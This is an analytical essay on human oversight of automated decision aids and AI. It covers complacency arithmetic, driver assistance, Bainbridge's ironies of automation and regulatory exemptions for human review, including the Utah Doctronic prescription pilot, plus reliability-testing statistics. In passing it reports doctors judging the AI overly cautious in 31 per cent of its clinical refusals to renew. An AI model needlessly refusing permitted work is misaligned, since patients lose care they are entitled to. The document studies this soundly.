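*Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* reanalyses a closer test, a 2026 experiment by Tan and colleagues in which sixty people used an automated aid to inspect smartphone screens for scratches. The aid began at 75 or 90 per cent reliability, then stayed the same or became 5 or 10 per cent less reliable without warning. When the drop was small, people were less likely to report a failure if the aid had started at 90 per cent. This fits the older finding that people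 are slower to notice problems in a system with a good record, though the aid did a much simpler job than a coding agent does.

The recent evidence supports part of the older finding. People accept wrong answers from current AI, in some cases most of the time, and a high starting reliability can keep them from noticing a small decline. These studies did not test whether a coding agent that errs half as often gets half as much scrutiny.

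### How many errors get through

Suppose people do check less as a machine improves. Whether the public ends up worse off depends on how quickly the catch rate falls compared with the machine's error rate. If the overseer never overturns a correct output, the share of cases that end up wrong is:

errors that get through = machine's error rate × (1 − catch rate)

Here are three invented systems:

| Machine's error rate | Catch rate | Errors that get through |
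|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 2% |
| 5% | 50% | 2.5% |
| 1% | 30% | 0.7% |

When the machine's error rate falls from 10 to 5 per cent, slightly more errors go uncaught, because the overseer becomes less vigilant and misses half of the machine's errors. At an error rate of 1 per cent, fewer errors go uncaught, even though the overseer is less vigilant.

Complacency can't cancel the gain if the new machine's error rate is below the old rate of uncaught errors. On this formula, the worst an overseer can do is catch nothing, which lets errors through at the machine's full error rate. In the example the old rate was 2 per cent, so any machine with an error rate below 2 per cent is an improvement even if its overseer catches nothing. A machine with a 5 per cent error rate is an improvement only if the overseer still catches more than 60 per cent of its errors, and one with a 3 per cent error rate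 only if they catch more than a third.

This favours large improvements in reliability over small ones. If overseers relax, a standard that cuts a system's error rate from 10 to 5 per cent could let more errors through than before, but one that cuts it to 1 per cent could not. A regulator who knows the old system's error rate and the share of errors its overseers caught can calculate how large the improvement must be to rule this out. Many organisations measure only the error rate.

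The rule fails in the recruiter experiment. By Collins's reading of the results, recruiters with the 75 per cent AI got about 24.6 per cent of decisions wrong. The better AI had an error rate of 15 per cent, so under the rule, recruiters using it should have made fewer errors. They got about 25.6 per cent wrong, which was no better than recruiters with the weaker AI and much worse than the better AI would have done alone. They must have overturned at least one in eight of its correct recommendations, even if they caught none of its mistakes.

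A fuller formula therefore adds the overseer's own mistakes:

wrong outcomes = machine's error rate × (1 − catch rate) + machine's success rate × share of correct outputs overturned

The rule holds only if the overseer does not start to wrongly overturn more correct outputs than before. The added term also matters more as machines improve. If a machine errs in 1 per cent of cases, an overseer who catches every error but overturns 2 per cent of the correct outputs leaves almost 2 per cent of cases wrong. The public would do better with no overseer, at least in ordinary cases. Collins draws this conclusion about the recruiters, and would take people out of simple prediction tasks like theirs.

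An overseer's catch rate can fall without the overseer becoming less careful, because the remaining errors may be harder to see. Suppose a coding agent makes 100 errors, of which 60 cause a visible failure and 40 are silent. A programmer who catches 90 per cent of the visible errors and 20 per cent of the silent ones catches 62 in total. The developer then tests the agent more thoroughly and removes 50 of the visible errors but only 10 of the silent ones, since ordinary tests are good at finding errors that cause failures. With the same care as before, the programmer now catches 15 of the remaining 40. The catch rate has fallen from 62 to 38 per cent, even though the number of missed errors has also fallen, from 38 to 25.

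When a catch rate used to measure human control falls, the remedy depends on the cause. A reminder or a different incentive may help if the overseer no longer looks, but an overseer left with only the subtle errors needs better tools or more time.

### Drivers who look away

Ordinary people face this problem every day when they use driver assistance. Many new cars can steer and control their speed on some roads, but the driver must stay alert and ready to take over. Engineers call this partial automation, or level 2 on a scale from 0 (manual driving) to 5 (full automation).

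In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) combined 41 studies (1,482 participants) that compared manual driving with partial automation. Nineteen of the studies took place on real roads and 22 in simulators. With the automation on, drivers were more likely to look away from the road and to do other things, such as use a phone, but their mental workload did not change significantly. These results give little support to the assumption that automation frees mental effort that drivers could spend watching for hazards.

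Some studies had different results. Vasta and Biondi mention one in which drivers looked at the car's touchscreen for slightly longer at a time but did not spend more time in total looking away from the road, and another in which their gaze was equally concentrated on the road with and without automation. The comparison is also between automation and no automation, not between a reliable system and an unreliable one. It therefore shows that drivers shift their attention when a machine takes over part of the job, but not how much further they would shift it if the machine made half as many mistakes.

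Carmakers respond by monitoring the driver. A common method is to measure whether the driver applies a little force to the steering wheel, and the car can warn an inattentive driver or turn the assistance off. *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* points out that drivers can defeat this by placing an object on the wheel. Even drivers who do keep a hand on the wheel may be looking elsewhere, or looking at the road while thinking about something else. Dissanayake and colleagues found a similar problem with programmers, who could keep clicking and checking without testing the part of the code that mattered.

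Switching the assistance off also has a drawback, because it gives control to a driver who has just stopped paying attention. The same paper suggests that a car should hand over control when it estimates that it is less reliable than the driver. By that standard, a car that is driving well should warn a distracted driver and keep steering until the driver is ready. Removing the assistance to punish inattention makes less sense as the assistance becomes more reliable.

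### Losing the skill to take over

The calculations so far weight every error equally. In ordinary cases, an overseer who catches fewer errors may do no harm, because there are fewer to catch. But the main reason to keep a person may be to handle rare cases that nobody designed for, and the overseer's loss of practice matters more in those cases.

Bainbridge explained why operators who mostly watch a machine may struggle to take over from it. An experienced plant operator changes a setting with a few smooth actions, while a beginner overshoots the target and has to correct repeatedly. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a machine may behave like a beginner when it fails. Knowledge fades too, since people remember best what they use often. Operators also need time to learn what the process is doing. Those who controlled plants by hand used to arrive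 15 to 30 minutes early for this, but an operator who takes over in an emergency has to act before they have that understanding.

Automation can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault becomes too large. The operator then has to take over a process that is already in trouble, which requires more skill than usual, despite having had less practice. Bainbridge worried that the first automated plants were relying on people who had learned to run them by hand, and that later generations would never acquire that skill. A programmer interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues described something similar, saying their coding skills were "getting rusty" because AI generated everything.

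In the invented example above, the overseer of the machine with a 10 per cent error rate corrects 800 errors over 10,000 cases. The overseer of the machine with a 1 per cent error rate corrects 30, and so gets less than a twenty-fifth of the practice. Both machines might also have one novel failure per 10,000 cases, which is no rarer in the improved machine because nobody thought to test for it. If each overseer catches these failures at their usual rate, the first misses 20 per cent of them and the second 70 per cent.

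Which system is better depends on how much harm a novel failure does. Per 10,000 cases, the more reliable machine lets 70 ordinary errors get through instead of 200, but it also adds, on average, half a missed novel failure. It is therefore the better choice unless one novel failure does more harm than 260 ordinary errors. A failure that bad is hard to imagine for a program that sorts job applications, but easy to imagine for an air defence system that might fire on an airliner.

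The calculation assumes that an attentive overseer is better than others at spotting a kind of failure they have never seen, and they may not be. It also assumes that the better machine has no advantage in unfamiliar conditions. If a standard required robustness as well as reliability, novel failures would be less likely, which would shift the comparison back in the better machine's favour.

### Keeping overseers alert

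Most remedies are meant to give overseers some of the experience of finding errors that they miss out on when a machine is reliable. One is to plant errors among the real outputs, so that the overseer always has something to find. In airport security, for example, software inserts pictures of fake weapons into X-ray images of passengers' bags and tells screeners whether they spotted them. Screeners can then expect to see a threat during a shift even if no passenger carries one.

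Bainbridge thought it would be a mistake to raise a computer's failure rate artificially, because the operator would stop trusting it. In a 1980 study by Ephrath, which Bainbridge cites, people performed worse with a computer's help because they made the decisions themselves anyway and checking the computer added to their work. Bainbridge's objection is strongest when the overseer can't tell planted errors from real ones. If the software reveals each planted error afterwards, as it does at airports, people can learn how reliable the machine is and still have a reason to look.

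A direct test of the method would compare catch rates on real errors with and without planted ones. Parasuraman and colleagues offer only indirect support. They found that people whose automation switched between high and low reliability noticed more of its failures than people whose automation had constant reliability. Planted errors might keep attention up in the same way, without making the real machine worse, but they still take time to review. Adding 100 planted errors to 10,000 cases with 100 real errors would double the number of errors the overseer has to find. If that raised the catch rate from 30 to 60 per cent, 40 real errors would get through instead of 70, which may well justify the extra work. An employer can use the same planted errors to measure how well oversight works.

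Another remedy is to have people review a sample of cases in full, including ones the machine classifies as routine. Conklin, Gao and North (2026) propose this in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* for sailors who monitor a submarine's computer network. Their design lets AI handle more alerts when the crew is busy, which could teach operators to approve whatever it does. To prevent that, the system would regularly send some cases for human review and keep a record of every alert it handled alone. They have not yet tested the design.

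Random review catches few errors. If 1 per cent of 10,000 outputs are wrong, a 5 per cent sample contains about five of the 100 errors. Random review is useful because it keeps people in practice and shows how often the machine is wrong. For both purposes, reviewers should probably reach their own answer before they see the machine's, because many people adopt a wrong suggestion once they have seen it.

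To keep operators skilled, Bainbridge suggested letting them run the process by hand for a short period in each shift. This adds more errors as the machine improves. If a person makes errors in 10 per cent of cases and the machine in 1 per cent, half an hour of manual work in an eight-hour shift raises the average error rate from 1 to almost 1.6 per cent. When that is unacceptable, operators need a simulator. A simple one can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but fast, accurate reactions require a realistic one. Neither can reproduce a fault that nobody has imagined, so Bainbridge recommended teaching general strategies for diagnosis instead of set responses. The most successful automated systems may therefore need the greatest investment in training.

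Rotating staff is cheaper, and it should help if attention fades within about half an hour. But rotation deals with boredom, not trust. A rested overseer who has never seen the system fail still has little reason to watch it closely, and Bailey and Scerbo found that monitoring got worse as people gained experience with a system.

The most promising remedy may be to change the machine so that people need less vigilance. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously" instead of getting gradually worse, and she wanted alarms for rare events and further alarms for when those alarms fail. The coding experiment supports this, since the same people who missed silent defects readily found the ones that made a check fail. A standard could require developers to make silent failures visible, for example by having the system stop when its inputs look unfamiliar. Someone must still notice when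 an alarm breaks, and false alarms cause the fatigue that reliability was supposed to reduce.

Some failures develop too fast for any of this to help. Bainbridge's example was a nuclear reactor that can go wrong within seconds, before even an alert, well-trained operator could work out what was happening. Such a plant needs a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. Bainbridge concluded that if engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, nobody should build the plant.

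## When do rules accept a human overseer instead of proof of reliability?

Bainbridge demanded a reliable automatic response for the reactor because nobody could step in fast enough. Conversely, many regulators ask for less proof that a machine works if a person can check its output or recover from its mistakes. For example, the US military's Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons has exempted some operator-supervised systems from senior review. Such rules rely on the person to do the checking, and they differ widely in how much evidence they require that the person will do so.

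### Aircraft software and cars

Engineers write aircraft software using software tools, such as programs that turn a diagram into code. Two industry standards, DO-178C for the aircraft software and DO-330 for the tools, determine when a company must qualify a tool, which means showing that it is dependable enough for the job. The FAA's *AC 20-115D* (2017) recognises both standards. A company must qualify a tool if it uses the tool to eliminate, reduce or automate a required process and does not verify the tool's output.

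A code generator that writes part of a flight-control program needs no qualification if engineers review and test its code as thoroughly as a colleague's, even if it makes mistakes every day. If they skip that work because they trust the generator, the company has to qualify it, and must use the most demanding of five levels where an error could cause a crash. A tool that only checks code usually falls into the least demanding level, because it can miss an error but can't add one. AdaCore, a company that makes programming tools, gives the example of a program that checks whether code follows a coding standard. The level can rise if engineers also use the result to skip other checks.

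According to a discussion paper from the Forum for Aeronautical Software (FAS), tools that help build other tools also need qualification if nobody verifies their output, unless the tool they help build is in the lowest level.

DO-178C lists what the reviews and tests must establish, so a glance at the screen does not count as verification. For the most critical software, someone other than the author has to do much of the checking. The company still has to produce evidence, but about the code instead of the generator. This evidence matters because a signature shows who approved the code but not what they checked. As Tan (2026) writes in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, recorded human acceptance "confers authority but not correctness".

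Carmakers use a more explicit trade-off between human control and machine reliability. Under ISO 26262, the international standard for faults in vehicle electronics, engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could hurt someone, how often the car is in a situation where the hazard could cause harm, and how easily the driver or others could avoid that harm. A table converts the three ratings into a safety level from A to D, with D the strictest, or into no special level.

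Take a power-steering fault that turns the wheel by itself on a motorway. It could kill, so it gets the highest severity rating, S3. People often drive on motorways, so it gets the highest exposure rating, E4. The required level then depends on the driver:

| Drivers who could avoid the harm | Controllability rating | Required safety level |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 90% | C3 | D |
| At least 90% | C2 | C |
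| At least 99% | C1 | B |

If engineers limit the steering motor's force so that nine drivers in ten can hold the wheel, the hazard moves from level D to level C. The target for random hardware failures then relaxes from fewer than one per 100 million hours of operation to fewer than one per 10 million. The factor of ten makes sense because, if drivers recover from nine failures in ten, ten times as many failures cause the same number of crashes.

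The standard also calls for some evidence about the drivers. Under its guidance, a C2 rating is adequately supported by a trial in which 20 out of 20 drivers cope. This test is lenient, because such a result shows with 95 per cent confidence only that at least about 85 per cent of drivers would cope, but many other regimes require no test of the human.

Engineers applying ISO 26262 assume a driver who is fit, licensed and taking due care. That is reasonable for a steering fault in a car the driver is steering, but less so for partial automation. Vasta and Biondi found that drivers look away from the road more when partial automation is on, so engineers who assume a watchful driver may give such a car a lower safety level than it needs.

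The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed sorting AI in aviation partly by how much authority the human keeps. In Tan's summary, Level 1 systems assist a person, Level 2 systems work with a person as a team, and sublevels depend on the system's function and the user's remaining authority. EASA uses the level, together with how critical the function is, to decide which of its objectives a developer must meet. More human authority therefore reduces the developer's obligations without removing them. But authority is a poor measure of ability, because a pilot who may reject any recommendation still has very little chance of catching a mistake with only two seconds to consider it.

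### Software whose reasoning a doctor can check

In the United States, having a human reviewer can exempt software from medical-device regulation. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally regulates software that helps diagnose or treat patients as a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains that the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded some decision software from the definition of a device. The law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the software that the FDA regulates "device" software and the software it does not regulate "non-device" software.

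To qualify for the exclusion, software must work with medical information and support a health professional's decisions, and it must not analyse medical images or signals. It must also be intended to let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on them when deciding about a patient. If the software meets all these conditions, its maker does not have to show the FDA how often it is right.

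A program that adjusts a drug dose for a patient's kidney function is a good candidate for relying on a human overseer, because it can display the laboratory result, the guideline and the arithmetic, and a doctor can repeat the calculation in a minute. A doctor can't as easily check a program that combines 200 variables into one risk score. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends that makers disclose the intended use, the patient population, the required inputs, and a plain-language account of how they developed and validated the algorithm. A doctor may be able to judge from this information whether the program is generally trustworthy, but not whether a particular patient's score is correct.

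Developers have a different complaint. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) says the disclosures in the FDA's 2022 guidance seemed "virtually impossible to meet", and that developers could not tell how to satisfy them without revealing proprietary information. But the software is exempt because a doctor can check its output, so the exemption is not justified if the developer will not reveal enough for the doctor to do that.

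The FDA's January 2026 guidance loosened one condition and elaborated on another. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, the agency will no longer enforce its requirements for some software that offers a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate. Earlier guidance had expected exempt software to offer a list of options. The change avoids padding lists with unsuitable options, but a doctor who sees one answer has nothing to compare it with. The National Law Review reports that the FDA will now consider the urgency of the decision and the software's level of automation when judging whether a clinician can really review the basis for a recommendation. An alert that requires action within minutes may therefore fall outside the exclusion, even if it displays its reasoning in full.

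This addition brings the rule closer to how people work. But the legal test still concerns what the software is intended to make possible, so nobody has to measure whether doctors actually review the basis or how many errors they find when they do.

### The European exemption

The EU AI Act makes a similar trade in the areas it lists as high-risk. Under Article 6(3), a system used in one of these areas is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. It has to fit at least one of four descriptions:

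- it performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into categories;
- it improves the result of something a person has already done, such as the wording of a letter;
- it detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review;
- it does preparatory work for an assessment.

A system that profiles individuals is always high-risk. Otherwise, providers judge for themselves whether their systems qualify, and must document their reasoning and show it to national authorities on request.

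The person who makes a decision often can't check the preparatory work behind it. Translation is a typical preparatory task. A program that translates a benefits claimant's letters does not decide the claim, but one mistranslated sentence can determine the outcome, and the official won't be able to spot the error if they can't read the original.

An exempt system does not have to meet Article 14's requirements on human oversight or Article 15's on accuracy and robustness. The exemption exists partly because a person remains in charge of the decision, yet the provider is not required to help that person oversee the system. This hardly matters for software that sorts documents, but it does for systems near the boundary of the exemption, where a provider has an incentive to describe an influential recommendation as preparation.

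### Removing the doctor from eye screening

Regulators can also allow less human oversight when there is better evidence that the machine works. The FDA did so in April 2018, when it authorised IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can lead to blindness. IDx-DR was the first system the agency allowed to give a screening result without a clinician interpreting the image, so clinics with no eye specialist could use it.

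Michael Abràmoff and colleagues reported the evidence that year in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices*. Their trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten US clinics. Clinic staff with no experience of retinal photography took the pictures after a short training course. The developers had fixed the algorithm beforehand, so they could not adjust it to the results. Specialists at a separate reading centre graded more detailed images of the same eyes.

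The trial set fixed thresholds, requiring the system to detect at least 85 per cent of patients with more than mild disease and correctly clear at least 82.5 per cent of the others. Among the 819 patients with usable results from both methods, it detected 173 of the 198 with more than mild disease and cleared 556 of the 621 others. Corrected for the trial's deliberate recruitment of extra high-risk patients, the rates were 87.2 and 90.7 per cent, both above the thresholds. However, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the detection rate ran from 81.8 to 91.2 per cent, so the true rate could be slightly below the threshold.

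Doctors check only the positive results. The system refers patients with a positive result to an eye specialist, who can correct false alarms, of which there were 65 in the trial. It tells patients with a negative result to return in 12 months, and no doctor looks at their pictures. The 25 patients whose disease it missed would have gone home reassured. The FDA therefore had good reason to want trial evidence on missed disease in particular, since nobody would discover those errors in time.

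The trial also tested the system as clinics would use it, with inexperienced staff taking the photographs. Good results on a collection of photographs taken by experts would have been weak evidence that a clinic could do without the specialist.

### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah is trying to gather the evidence while people use the system. Since January 2026, the company Doctronic's AI has processed requests to renew prescriptions for 192 drugs, including treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. According to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), the aim is to help patients who struggle with cost and a shortage of doctors. Patients prove their identity, photograph their medicine or its label, and answer questions about side effects, allergies and other drugs. The AI then recommends a renewal of 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor.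 It may not handle controlled substances, change a treatment or start a new one.

State and federal laws technically do not let an AI refill prescriptions. According to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), Utah waived the requirements, and the FDA signalled that it did not plan to intervene.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) reduces human review in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a doctor checks every prescription renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, doctors check every decision afterwards. From then on, they review 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month. The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but its list of benchmarks sets no required score.

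In a letter dated April 20, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board, which advises the state on doctors' licences, complained that the board had learned of the agreement only after the fact and asked for the pilot's immediate suspension (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The state refused the next day. *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026) explained that a licensed doctor was reviewing every renewal, "ensuring the program is already operating safely at the standard of care". This is a reasonable argument, but it applies only during the first phase. Moving to the second phase requires evidence about the AI itself.

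Doctronic's own doctors supplied the early evidence. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases during the first five months, and that the reviewing doctor agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. A second doctor reviewed the case when the first wanted more information. In 97 per cent of cases, at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. Doctors judged the AI overly cautious in 31 per cent of the cases where it had declined to renew for clinical reasons.

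The 97 per cent figure is biased in the AI's favour. Only cases that the first doctor questioned went to a second, so the extra review could raise the approval rate but never lower it. Reviewing a sample of approved cases might have found some that the first doctor should have stopped. Both doctors also worked from the information the AI had gathered, so if it failed to ask about a symptom, they might not know there was anything to disagree about.

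State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the medical board, reports that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as with each other. It also reports that the disagreements generally involved mild risk, that officials had removed one drug from the list, and that an independent evaluation had begun. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, recorded no reports of serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefit. An outside security test had found possible weaknesses to deliberate misuse.

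The American College of Physicians (ACP) objected in June that agreement rates alone do not show that the AI is safe for independent use, and that a refill request can be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse. Sampling in the later phases would show whether the AI was getting worse, but it would do little to protect individual patients. In the early data, neither doctor endorsed 3 per cent of renewals. If the same share were inappropriate at full scale, there would be 30 inappropriate renewals in every 1,000 a month. A 5 to 10 per cent sample would include about two or three of them, and only after the patients had received the drugs. How much this matters depends on the drug, since the list includes both vitamin D and apixaban, a blood thinner that can cause serious bleeding.

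Seven months after its launch, the pilot was still in its first phase, with doctors approving every renewal. Utah nevertheless approved three more pilots in October 2026, covering first prescriptions for acne, prescription refills and care plans for pelvic-floor therapy, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that the acne system, from Nolla Health, also has three stages of physician review. All three new systems could eventually work without human review, according to Vaidya (2026) in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*. The state announced outside evaluators at the same time, as Stevens (2026) reports in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*. Independent evaluators should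 help with a weakness of the first pilot, in which the company seeking less oversight employed the people who assessed whether oversight was needed.

### Does this reward nominal oversight?

A company that can avoid a trial by promising human review has a reason to promise it, whether or not the review works. Ben Green made the best-known case against such promises in a 2022 article, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. Green surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms and compared them with research on how people use algorithmic advice. The research suggested that people can't reliably provide the oversight the policies expect.

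Green also claims that the policies can make things worse, because they make faulty or controversial algorithms seem acceptable. An agency that could not defend a risk score as accurate can defend it by saying that an official makes the final decision. Green would shift the burden of proof to agencies. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, then submit both to democratic review.

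In a 2019 article, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish developed the idea of the "moral crumple zone", the overseer who absorbs the blame for an accident. Unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver, this one protects the technology and its makers. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room led operators to think it had closed. The light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it. The operators relied on the light and received much of the blame.

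The same could happen to a doctor who approves AI renewals from an incomplete history. Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, has criticized the Utah contract for leaving it unclear who is accountable for injuries, TechTarget reports. The state has since said that its improvements to the pilot include new terms to clarify liability.

In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argue that lawmakers often fall into what they call the "MABA-MABA trap", named after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Lawmakers see a weakness in an algorithm, add a person who seems to have the matching strength, and expect the combination to have the strengths of both. But a person and a machine working together have problems that neither has alone, including automation bias and hurried handovers. Crootof and her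 co-authors want lawmakers to regulate the combined system and decide what the person is there to do. That person may correct errors, take over in an emergency, explain decisions, protect the dignity of those affected, slow a process down or take responsibility when something goes wrong.

Only some of these jobs can replace evidence that a machine works, which matters for rules that require less proof when a human is involved. Someone who catches errors reduces the harm a poor machine does, while someone who only signs the form or gives an applicant a person to talk to may be valuable for other reasons but does not change the error rate. A rule that requires only that "a human" be involved does not distinguish between these roles.

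Defenders of human review can reply that it is often the proportionate safeguard. If an error is easy to see and undo, full proof of reliability is expensive and adds little protection. Engineers can test generated code before any aircraft flies with it, and a doctor can recalculate a dose before prescribing it. Requiring a 900-patient trial in such cases would keep useful tools out of clinics, including small or specialised ones whose makers could never recruit that many patients.

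Green's evidence does not refute this, because much of the research on public algorithms concerns predictions about people, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. The official can't see at the time whether the prediction is wrong, and may never find out. Such cases don't show that people are unable to check a sum. The criticism is much more persuasive against rules that treat outputs an official can check the same as outputs an official can't.

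### What the overseer must be able to do

The car standard suggests a way to state the condition. If an overseer catches a share *c* of a machine's errors, and adds none of their own, the machine can make this many times more errors for the same amount of harm:

permissible increase in errors = 1 ÷ (1 − *c*)

An overseer who catches 90 per cent of an AI's errors justifies a tenfold increase in its permitted error rate, which is the relaxation that ISO 26262 gives for moving from level D to level C. An overseer who catches half justifies only a doubling. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, people accepted 61 per cent of the AI's wrong suggestions. Even if they had corrected all the rest, they would have justified an error rate only about 1.6 times as high.

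The formula also shows why human review can't completely replace evidence about the machine. Suppose a regulator will tolerate one uncaught error per 1,000 cases. The overseer must catch 90 per cent of the errors if the machine is wrong once in 100 cases, but 98 per cent if it is wrong five times in 100. Without an estimate of the machine's error rate, the regulator can't say how good the overseer has to be. So even a rule that accepts less proof of reliability should require evidence of a rough upper limit on how often the machine fails.

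The overseer's catch rate has to be measured on this machine's errors, under their actual workload. The overseer also needs a source of information that the machine does not control, such as the original letter, the patient or a laboratory result. Otherwise they can check only whether the machine's conclusion follows from its own account of the case.

Human overseers must be able to act before the harm becomes permanent. A review the next day is probably soon enough for a renewed vitamin prescription, but it may not be for a blood thinner. For a missed eye disease, a review after a year may be too late to save some of the patient's sight. Overseers must also be free to disagree without penalty, or the share of errors they catch will depend on how willing they are to displease their employer.

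Human review can stop justifying an exemption as the number of cases grows. A doctor who has five minutes for each of 20 renewals a day will have only 30 seconds for each of 200, even if the rule, the software and the doctor stay the same. An exemption based on human review should therefore have a volume limit, above which the company must either add reviewers or prove that the software needs less review.

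## How much testing does a reliability requirement demand?

A company that wants to prove that its software needs less review has to run the software on many cases and count the failures. The number of cases needed rises steeply as the requirement gets stricter.

### The rule of three

Suppose a rule lets a program fail in at most 1 of every 1,000 cases. Testers run it on *n* cases, chosen at random from the kind it will meet in use, and it gets every one right. If the program's true failure rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of such a clean result is:

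(1 − *p*)ⁿ

A program that fails once in 1,000 cases will get through 100 of them without a failure about 90 per cent of the time, so a clean run of 100 shows very little. Testers usually want a program at the limit to have only a 5 per cent chance of passing, which is what they mean by 95 per cent confidence. Setting the formula equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so:

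upper limit on the failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

Under the statistical rule of three, testers need about 3,000 cases without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, and about 30,000 to show that it is below 1 in 10,000. Each tenfold reduction in the permitted failure rate therefore takes ten times as many tests, but it prevents fewer additional failures. Going from 1 failure in 100 to 1 in 1,000 prevents 90 failures per 10,000 cases, and going on to 1 in 10,000 prevents only nine more.

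Overseers need even more testing to learn where a system is weak. A hospital with five makes of scanner needs about 3,000 error-free results to show that a program errs less than once in 1,000 scans on average across all five, but about 15,000 to show this for each make.

Most programs fail now and then during a test, and each failure makes the test longer:

| Failures during the test | Cases needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 |
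|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4,740 |
| 2 | 6,300 |
| 5 | 10,510 |

If a program fails once in 3,000 cases, testers can claim only that its failure rate is below about 1 in 630. They also can't extend the test to 4,740 cases whenever the first 3,000 contain a failure. That would give a program whose failure rate is right at the limit a second chance, raising its odds of passing from 5 per cent to almost 8. Before they start, testers have to fix the length of the test and the number of failures they will allow.

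Short tests also reject good programs. A program that fails once in 2,000 cases fails half as often as the rule allows, yet it has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 3,000 cases without a failure. A test of 19,400 cases that allows 12 failures would pass it about 80 per cent of the time, while protecting equally well against bad programs. So a developer who wants to be fairly sure of passing needs either a much longer test or a system far more reliable than the rule requires.

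### Failure rates too low to test

Critical systems on airliners often must have less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this requirement is not excessive. Even at that rate, a given critical system has about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure in 30 years across a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, and each aircraft has many critical systems. The requirement they quote excludes software faults, an exemption they consider unreasonable.

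By the rule of three, testers would need three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years with one copy of the system. Butler and Finelli made a similar calculation at NASA in 1993 in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, using a stricter requirement of one failure per billion ten-hour flights. They found that testers would wait an average of more than a million years to see a single failure with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

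Developers can try to shorten the wait by fixing each bug they find and extrapolating from the improvement so far. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from six programs. For one of them, the trend implied that developers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and that finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years. Common bugs show up early and rare ones late, so progress slows. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command and control system whose total testing time grew almost twelvefold between its 40th and 130th failures, while the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

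These results concern extreme requirements. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Standards are therefore unlikely to require quantification, and companies that only follow the standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

### Driverless cars

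A driverless car has no driver to correct it, so the case for allowing it on the road depends heavily on evidence about the car itself. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research institute RAND, calculated how much test driving would supply that evidence. The US road death rate is 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate is no worse, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night.

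Showing that the fleet is safer than human drivers takes much longer. If its true death rate were 20 per cent below theirs, it would have to drive about 11 billion miles for an 80 per cent chance of proving the difference. For injuries, which are far more common, the same comparison takes 161 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not establish a car's effect on deaths by test driving before release.

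By the end of June 2026, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. It reports 82 per cent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 95 per cent fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death (about three instead of 58). These differences are far too large to be due to chance.

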